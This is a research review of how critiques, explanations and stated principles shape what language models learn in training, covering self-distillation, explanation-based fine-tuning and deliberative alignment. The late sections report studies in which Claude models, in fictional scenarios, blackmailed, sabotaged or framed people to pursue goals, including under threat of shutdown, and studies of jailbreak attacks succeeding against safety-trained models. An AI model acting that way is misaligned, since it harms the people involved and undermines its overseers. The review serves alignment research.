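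Hübotter and colleagues compared kinds of feedback for SDPO on programming problems. The feedback included program output, such as error messages and failed tests, and correct solutions from the policy's own successful attempts.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
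| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding program output to a correct solution left the teacher's accuracy unchanged but improved the trained policy by 5.7 points. The output describes what went wrong in a particular attempt, so it resembles a critique more than the solution does. Showing the teacher the original attempt made the results worse, because the teacher then tended to repeat it.

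SDPO also gives each token its own credit, which could explain its lead over GRPO regardless of what the feedback contains. To test this, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so some of the benefit came from the feedback itself. These tests reuse the training problems, so they don't show how well the gains carry over to new ones.

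Text2Grad (2025) also aims for finer credit by turning a critique into rewards for particular stretches of an answer. In the ibuprofen reply, the careless advice could lose points while the polite opening kept them. Song and colleagues object that this still reduces the text to numbers much like ordinary rewards. The policy would learn which sentence was at fault but not why.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) covered a wider range of tasks, comparing 16 kinds of extra information on three benchmarks for agents. Again, how much a text helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the policy would learn. A better predictor was whether the text changed the teacher's probabilities more at the policy's mistakes than elsewhere, which is close to what Maniparambil and colleagues measured. The study also found that fixed extra information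 could become redundant as training went on and could encourage overfitting on small datasets.

Even a teacher that is always correct can teach the policy nothing, as *PAST* (2026) proves with a simple example. Suppose an answer is a string of ten zeros and ones that is correct only if all ten digits are the same. A policy that picks each digit at random succeeds about once in 500 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the policy's attempt and repeats it ten times, so it always succeeds. But the policy has to pick the other nine digits before the last one is available. Over many attempts, the teacher recommends 0 as often as 1 at every position. The policy already picks them equally often, so training doesn't change it.

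Advice cancels out in this way when it depends on something the policy can't infer from what it sees. A reason that applies to many questions is less prone to this. For example, the advice to ask which tablets a user takes is the same for every question that doesn't name them, so repeated updates can add up. Stated reasons may therefore have an advantage over answers, though the proof doesn't involve critiques.

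### How style and tone affect what the policy learns

A policy can also learn to write as if it had its teacher's extra information. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), policies trained with solutions in the teacher's context later wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had seen only the question. The solutions had greatly improved the teacher's accuracy, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed this problem. About 3 per cent of tokens accounted for 52 per cent of the total difference between teacher and policy, so a few words can dominate an update.

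Maniparambil and colleagues cite two other related studies. *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne and colleagues, 2026) found that the extra information biases the teacher. Pan and colleagues, who developed RLCSD, found that the teacher and policy differed mainly in style, not in the words that matter to the task.

Song and colleagues prompt the policy to write each revision as a fresh answer, without mentioning the critique or the earlier attempt. This should keep the most obvious traces of both out of the training data, but it can't remove subtler ones, such as unexplained confidence in a conclusion that came from the critique.

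That kind of confidence may be especially harmful to models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) trained five such models using a teacher that had the solutions in its context, and their accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. The training made the models less likely to correct themselves, and they considered alternatives at fewer points, since a teacher that already has the solution has little need to do either. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, notes that giving the teacher solutions does help models trained mainly to follow instructions.

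Critiques may avoid this harm, since they made the teacher more likely to write "Wait" after a mistake. But Song's and Maniparambil's teams both used instruction-following models in their main critique-based runs. Only the four-puzzle pilot trained a model built for long reasoning.

The form of a critique also affects the revisions it produces. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) had seven models revise translations after reading feedback. A rewriting model changed the feedback's tone, format or amount of detail, with instructions to keep the score, main issue and recommendation the same. An automatic quality measure graded the revisions out of 100.

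| Feedback | Average quality after revision |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 82.1 |
| Brief | 83.3 |
| Detailed | 80.7 |
| Neutral tone | 83.5 |
| Positive tone | 81.8 |
| Negative tone | 81.7 |
| Structured format | 83.7 |
| Free text | 83.4 |

Brief feedback beat detailed feedback for every model and in all six translation directions, and it also did better on a second quality measure. The results for tone and format are less certain. Structured feedback showed no clear benefit on the second measure. Negative rewrites often made the original assessment harsher, and only 7 of 12 sampled fully preserved it. Rewriting can also make revisions worse by itself, since versions meant to stay close to the original wording led to revisions 1.9 points worse.

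The unrevised translations averaged 83.5, so most feedback made them worse on average. In a separate test on 2,700 examples, asking for a second version without feedback improved translations by 0.4 points. A longer critique may give more reasons but still produce a worse revision, perhaps because the reviser tries to act on too many details.

Liu and colleagues didn't train any policies. If these effects carried over to training on revisions, two judges that gave the same score and the same main criticism could produce different policies just because one wrote a longer critique. Song and colleagues' method limits the damage by giving a negative advantage to revisions that score below the average first attempt. That protection depends on accurate scores, and it doesn't apply to SDPO, whose advantage doesn't include a score.

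### Critics rewarded for successful revisions

To improve a policy's critiques of its own answers, Song and colleagues rewarded each critique with the score of the revision that followed. On mathematics, the policy gained about as much from repeated self-revision as one trained without this reward. Adding critique prediction, which taught the policy to write the critiques the external judge would have written, brought a significant further gain.

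A more basic weakness is that the reward gives a critic that can supply the answer no incentive to explain. Suppose one critique of the ibuprofen reply points out that the reply never asks which tablets the user takes, and another gives a better reply in full. The second critique is likely to score at least as well, because the policy only has to copy the reply it contains. If the policy then trains on the revision alone, the text it trains on may be identical in both cases.

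Critics can reveal answers even without such a reward. Maniparambil and colleagues told their critics to quote each mistake and explain it in one short sentence. On a question about the residue of a function, GPT-5.2 quoted the right sentences, but one of its explanations ended with the final answer. Qwen3-1.7B did worse on a logic puzzle. It quoted fragments of the policy's wrong conclusion, described most of them as correct, and then copied the answer from the solution it had been shown.

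Filtering final answers out of critiques would keep the critic from stating the answer outright, though a detailed hint can reveal nearly as much. Another option is to reward the critic for how well the policy does on a different question to which the same reason applies. The critic would then get no reward for copying the answer to the original question.

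## Whether a policy applies a stated reason to new cases

Suppose every training question that leaves out an important fact is about medicines. A policy could score well either by asking for the missing fact, as the judge's critiques recommend, or by asking which tablets the user takes whenever a drug name appears. Both habits produce the same answers to medical questions, so a higher score on new medical questions can't show which habit the policy has learned. The first-attempt gains that Song and colleagues found on logic puzzles have the same limitation, because the same generator produced the training and test puzzles.

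Real training data contain many accidental patterns like this, and larger models learn them too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example answers. The models had learned to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to drop the usual "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". All three sizes had clearly learned such patterns, though the smallest model followed them most consistently.

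To tell whether a policy learned the stated reason or a shortcut, researchers need training cases where both give the same answer and test cases where they give different answers.

### When colour, shape and texture agree

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on agents in a simulated room. The agent saw the room as an image and earned a reward for picking up the odd one out. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. It might be the only green object, the only triangle and the only striped object, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while a fourth had no unique feature.

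During training, three groups of agents also learned to predict short explanations supplied by the environment. The explanations mentioned only colour for one group, only shape for another, and only texture for the third. A fourth group had no explanations. The agents never received an explanation as input, and the explanations didn't affect the reward.

Agents without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents that learned to predict explanations chose by the feature named in them more than 85 per cent of the time. The reward was the same for every group, so it can't account for the difference. The agents that learned to predict explanations had internalised the reason those explanations gave.

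The mechanism is probably the same as in critique prediction for language models. To predict that an object is "uniquely square", the agent has to represent shape in its memory, and the part of the network that chooses actions reads from the same memory. In related tasks, explanations taken at random from other rooms didn't help. Neither did giving the agent explanations as input. Similarly, Song's policies learned to use critiques in context but didn't always do better without them.

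The experiment differs in several ways from a judge training a language model. A program wrote the explanations, so they were always true. The agents began with no knowledge of language and learned from many repetitions of similar sentences. The explained feature never conflicted with the reward. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can determine an agent's choice when the reward leaves it open, but it doesn't show that they can outweigh a reward for something else.

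In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with agents that learned without reward, by imitating an expert's recorded actions. These agents also followed the explained feature.

The same study gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the prompt's four worked examples, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to discover by experiment that the third feature mattered in a new case. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The model learned from the prompt, with no change to its weights, and wrote its own explanations during the test. The result therefore doesn't show what a policy retains from training on explanations.

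### A number in place of the critique

The agents in the 2021 study received either an explanation or nothing extra. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to comparing a critique with a score. They trained policies for eight simulated control tasks, such as parking a car and putting a lid on a box, from a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality.

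A rule-based program wrote a label for every action in the data, describing the stage of the task, whether the action was good and how to adjust the movement. A small language model, the captioner, learned to predict these labels from the situation and the action, and its weights were then frozen. The policy learned to copy the expert's actions while also minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\max(0,\;C_{\text{policy}}-C_{\text{expert}})$$

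Here C is the captioner's average prediction error on the expert's label, given either the policy's action or the expert's own. If the expert's label describes moving towards the left-hand block and the policy moves right, the captioner assigns that label a lower probability and the loss rises.

One control replaced each label with a single number in a similar loss, and another replaced it with categories for the same three items. The table gives percentage success rates on four of the tasks for a simple policy network.

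| Task | Imitation alone | Number | Categories | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing two blocks to targets | 34.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 47.2 |
| Putting a lid on a box | 54.8 | 63.6 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Parking a car | 96.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Hammering a nail | 96.0 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 99.2 |

Verbal labels matched or beat numerical labels on all eight tasks. But a number leaves out most of the information in a verbal label, so this comparison mainly shows that more information helps. Category labels keep the same three kinds of information without the sentences. Verbal labels beat them on six tasks and lost on two. With a more elaborate policy, which builds each action by gradually removing noise, verbal labels matched or beat both numerical and category labels on every task.

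The labels had to be accurate to help. When Yang and colleagues shuffled them among the actions in the box task, the success rate fell from 80.4 to 55.6 per cent, about the same as with imitation alone. Labels written by o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did no better, at 55.2 per cent. They agreed with the program's movement guidance only 18.8 per cent of the time. A judge is much more like a general-purpose model than a rule-based program, so this result suggests that a judge's words may not help a policy when its judgement is poor.

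At test time, the policies worked without labels or a captioner, and some tasks placed objects in positions not covered in training. But the labels always agreed with the expert's actions, so the policies may have applied what the labels described, or the labels may only have helped them copy the expert more precisely.

### Explanations and false cues in language models

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, applied the test with separated features to a language model, GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on sets of 1,000 examples in which an irrelevant cue always accompanied one of the two labels. For example, in one set every offensive post mentioned a username and no inoffensive post did. The test examples had no such pattern. One version learned to give only the label, and the other learned to write a human annotator's explanation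 and then the label.

On a fact-checking task, training with a cue lowered accuracy by an average of 15.1 points for the label-only model and 6.0 for the model that explained. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 20.3 and 4.9 points. Explaining helped less on the other two tasks. When the training data contained no cue, learning to explain lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, by up to 4 points.

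Part of the gain didn't depend on what the explanations meant. Ludan and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different example with the same label. Averaged over two tasks, this raised accuracy by 2.85 points over training on labels alone, compared with 10.25 for the original explanations. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern with a Mistral model. Fine-tuning with random tokens in place of explanations beat fine-tuning without explanations, and real explanations beat both. Comparing training with explanations to training without them therefore overstates the effect of the reasons.

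GPT-3 also wrote an explanation before each test answer. Training may have changed which features it relied on, or writing the explanation may have directed it to the relevant features during the test. Testing a model that learned from explanations but gives only the label would help separate these effects.

Earlier evidence was less favourable. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022) concluded that training models to explain themselves can make them less robust. Ludan and colleagues note that the effect was more positive for larger models in that study, as in their own.

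### Training on principles

Developers now use stated principles to train models for safety. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a model receives written safety rules along with a request, reasons about the rules, and then answers. A reward model with access to the rules filters these examples. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

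The reasons in these examples come from the model itself, not from a judge's critique. After training, the model is no longer given the rules, but it still reasons about them in writing before it answers. OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, greatly outperformed GPT-4o on safety tests and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning the rules.

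*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* gives a reason to expect some benefit. It finds that ordinary refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, which fail against new kinds of attack. Safety improved markedly when researchers sampled several answers to the same attack and kept the best, so the models had enough knowledge to answer safely but didn't use it reliably.

A model trained to write the right reasons may still not act on them consistently. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still gave unsafe answers, often after such reasoning. For many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single attempt, more than half of eight attempts were safe.

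Unsafe answers also tended to produce internal activations closer to those of the original model, before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each request and kept the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. This lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 28, 31 and 35 per cent on three benchmarks, and the gains persisted after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model keeps old habits alongside the new reasoning. The similarity in activations fits that explanation but doesn't prove that the old habits caused the unsafe answers.

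The most direct comparison between reasons and behaviour is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional scenarios in which Claude could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

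For another training set, they told Claude to think carefully about its ethics and values when writing the responses, then removed that instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but its responses now contained more ethical reasoning. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a comparison using sets of equal size gave similar results. The instruction also called for the assistant to be open and to defer to humans on final decisions, so it may have changed more than the reasoning. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the stated reasons alone.

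A third training set tested transfer more directly. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the test Claude has the opportunity to do wrong. This set had only 3 million tokens but worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, and it produced better results on a broader assessment of Claude's behaviour. A habit such as refusing to blackmail an executive in a story about an AI's shutdown would not explain these results, because the user faces the dilemma in the training conversations.

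Results on familiar scenarios could be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice conversations are also the closest example of using a critique. In the last step of preparing them, Claude reviewed each conversation against a relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response. The trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases without this step and in about 1 per cent with it. This resembles training on revisions, although Claude did the review and the rewriting together and no separate judge wrote a critique. In the test, the model wasn't given the principles, but it could write out its reasoning before acting.

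Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents weren't examples of Claude responding to users. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, but larger training sets may have improved both, so the correlation doesn't show that recall changed behaviour.

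### An experiment that sets the words against the score

In all of these experiments, the reasons supported the behaviour that training encouraged, or at least didn't conflict with it. No known experiment has trained a language model with critiques that name one feature and scores that reward another, though it would be fairly simple to run.

The reward model's critique could praise answers for asking about a missing fact, while its score is higher for answers that include a specific safety warning. As in the earlier example of empathy and bullet points, the score can favour one feature over the other only if some answers, say 10 per cent, contain just one of them.

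Researchers could write a fixed set of answers to questions about medicines. In 90 per cent of the set, high-scoring answers would contain a question about a missing fact, a specific warning and the phrase "this depends on your circumstances", while low-scoring answers would contain none of these. In the other 10 per cent, answers with the warning and the phrase but no question would score high, and answers with only the question would score low. For those answers, an accurate critique about missing facts would contradict the score.

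Four copies of one policy would train on the same answers and scores. They would differ only in the critiques they also learned to predict:

| Training condition | Critiques the policy learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Score alone | None |
| Conflicting critiques | Assess whether the answer asks about the missing fact |
| Matching critiques | Assess whether the answer gives a specific warning |
| Placebo critiques | The conflicting critiques, each moved to an answer to a different question |

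The test would use questions on new subjects, with no critiques present. For the question about cleaning a worktop with vinegar, researchers would supply three answers of similar length, each with only one of the features, and measure which one the policy assigned the highest probability. They would also have the policy write its own answers, including to questions with nothing missing. The policy trained on conflicting critiques would give the clearest result.

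| What the policy learned | Preferred answer about vinegar | Number of days in a leap year | Comparison with the other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | "What is the worktop made of?" | 366 | Asks about missing facts more often than the other three |
| The score | "Yes, but never mix it with bleach." | 366, perhaps with a needless warning | Gives warnings about as often as with the score alone |
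| The wording | "Yes, but this depends on your circumstances." | 366, perhaps with the same phrase | Uses the phrase about as often as with the score alone |

The placebo matters because critiques about missing facts might make a policy ask more questions even when the critiques don't match the answers. A language model may also tend toward questions or warnings before training. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with the roles exchanged, so that the critiques credit warnings and the score rewards questions.

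Researchers could also vary the share of training answers that have one of the two features without the other. If that share were zero, the score would favour neither feature, as in Lampinen's experiment with colour, shape and texture. As the share rose, the score would favour warnings more strongly over questions. If the policy asked about missing facts at low shares but not at higher ones, the share at which it stopped would measure how strongly the critiques influenced it relative to the score.
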